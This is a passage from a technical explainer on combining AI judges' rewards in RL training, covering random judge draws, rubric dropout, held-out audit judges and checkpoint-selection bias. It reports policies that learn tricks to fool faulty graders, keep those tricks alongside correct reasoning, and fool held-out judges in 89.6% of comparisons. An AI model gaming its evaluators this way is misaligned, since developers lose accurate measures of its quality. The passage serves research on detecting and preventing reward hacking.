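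The two rules do differ somewhat when the rewards are used in best-of-n or GRPO. In the earlier example with three answers, C had the highest mean, so best-of-3 always returned it. If one randomly chosen judge ranks all three, C wins two thirds of the time and A, the answer without a zero, wins the rest. If one judge scores a whole GRPO group, normalization also stops judges with widely spread scores from having more influence than the others. These effects may be useful, but they are unrelated to strategyproofness, which removes an incentive to misreport that fixed judges don't have.

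Randomness changes the incentives more when the developer combines it with a strict rule. Suppose the developer draws three of five judges at random and rewards an answer only if all three accept it. An answer that satisfies three of the five judges then earns the reward 10% of the time, one that satisfies four earns it 40% of the time, and one that satisfies all five always earns it. This gives partial credit but still rewards broad approval far more. If all five judges score every answer anyway, the developer can use 0.1, 0.4 and 1 as the rewards and avoid the noise of the random draw.

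### Leaving out rubric criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomize a rubric's criteria instead of the judges. At each training step, they remove a random share of a prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three, and score all the responses to that prompt on the rest. They trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy on separate prompts with their own rubrics.

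Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the largest medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising. The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600.

| Subject and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
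| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The medical gains are unreliable. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once, but they repeated the 4-billion-parameter medical run with 50% dropout. The second run scored 23.1, no better than training without dropout, so the largest medical gain in the table may be luck. The science gains are larger and appear at every model size, but the largest model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

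It is not obvious why leaving out criteria at random would help. If each criterion is equally likely to be left out, a response's expected lead over its group shrinks by the same factor whichever criteria produced the lead, and GRPO's normalization largely cancels that factor. The expected reward is therefore still a weighted sum, so a response can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones.

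Yang and colleagues suggest that when criteria are dropped at random, the noise may let a model learn more steadily from broad improvements than from a trick that satisfies one criterion. Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. With half of the criteria dropped at random, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first loses its whole lead half of the time and the second only one time in 16. They call this explanation an intuition rather than an established mechanism, and much of the noise should average out over many steps.

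GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also contribute. The standard deviation depends on which criteria remain, so when dropout removes the criteria on which responses differ most, the division enlarges the minor differences that are left. The average normalized reward then differs slightly from what the full rubric would have given, though it isn't clear that this shift favours honest answers.

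A comparison by Yang and colleagues suggests that dropout does more than slow the policy down, which would be a simpler explanation. They compared medical policies at the point where the training judge wrongly credited 40% of criteria. The stronger judge gave the policy trained with dropout 31.3% and the one trained without it 28.5%. Researchers could test the noise explanation by keeping every criterion and adding equally large random noise to the reward.

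Dropout works less well when several criteria check for the same thing, because those that remain still reward the same trick. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the comparisons they report, but the largest difference again depends on which of the two 4-billion-parameter medical runs they used. Dropping too many criteria can also lower scores. At a dropout rate of about 60%, the largest medical model scored 27.7, below the run without dropout.

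### Judges kept out of training

The stronger judge in these experiments is a *held-out judge*, which scores the policy but doesn't affect its reward. It can reveal errors in the training panel that no aggregation rule would correct. Because it scores far fewer responses than the training judge, developers can also afford to use a better model for it. Yang and colleagues' held-out judge cost 20 times as much per word as the one they trained against.

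Their results suggest that acting on such an audit may help more than dropout does. The largest science model peaked at 67.5% without dropout. With dropout it averaged 57.4% later in training, so a developer would have had a much better policy by stopping the run without dropout at its peak. The best scores with and without dropout differed by at most 0.6 points for the largest medical model and 2.3 points for the largest science model.

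However, choosing the best checkpoint is a form of best-of-n, with the held-out judge's score as the reward. A developer who audits every 20 steps of a 600-step run chooses among 30 checkpoints. If all 30 were equally good and the audit scores had independent random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the winner's score would be about two points too high on average. Successive checkpoints resemble one another, so the real bias is probably smaller. It grows if the developer also uses the audit to choose a dropout rate, a filter threshold or a panel.

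Scoring the chosen version on new prompts removes only the part of this bias that comes from the choice of prompts. Repeated selection will also favour versions that suit the judge's own preferences, such as a preference for long answers, and new prompts don't correct for that. For the final check, a developer needs a judge or human raters whose verdicts haven't influenced any earlier choice. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly an audit judge becomes less useful with repeated use.

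If the audit score becomes part of the reward, the judge is no longer held out. Adding the score can still be worthwhile when the audit is exact. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader on some training steps and a faulty one on the rest. Using the perfect grader on every tenth step was enough to restart progress in stalled training, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trick that fooled the faulty grader and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. An AI judge in place of the perfect grader would give the policy another set of errors to exploit.

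A policy can even fool a judge it has never trained against. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, policies trained against reasoning judges also fooled the held-out judge and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. This is another reason to include human ratings or exact tests in the audit.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the rules for a panel of five judges. The last two columns assume that each judge independently misjudges 10% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, that a fifth of the policy's answers are good, and that GRPO uses groups of eight. No rule in the table protects against an error that all five judges share.

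| Rule | Captured judges it survives | Can other judges' approval make up for a rejection? | Good answers rejected | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of verdicts | None fully, as each controls a fifth of the reward | Yes | None outright | Under 1% |
| One random judge per response | None fully, as each decides a fifth of the time | Yes, on average | 10% | 9%, but noisier rewards |
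| Majority vote | 2 | Yes, if three accept | 0.9% | 16% |
| Median score | 2 | Yes, if three scores are high | None outright | Few, if scores are finely graded |
| Unanimity | 4 | No | 41% | 37% |
| Minimum score | 4 | No | None outright, but the harshest score counts | Few, if scores are finely graded |
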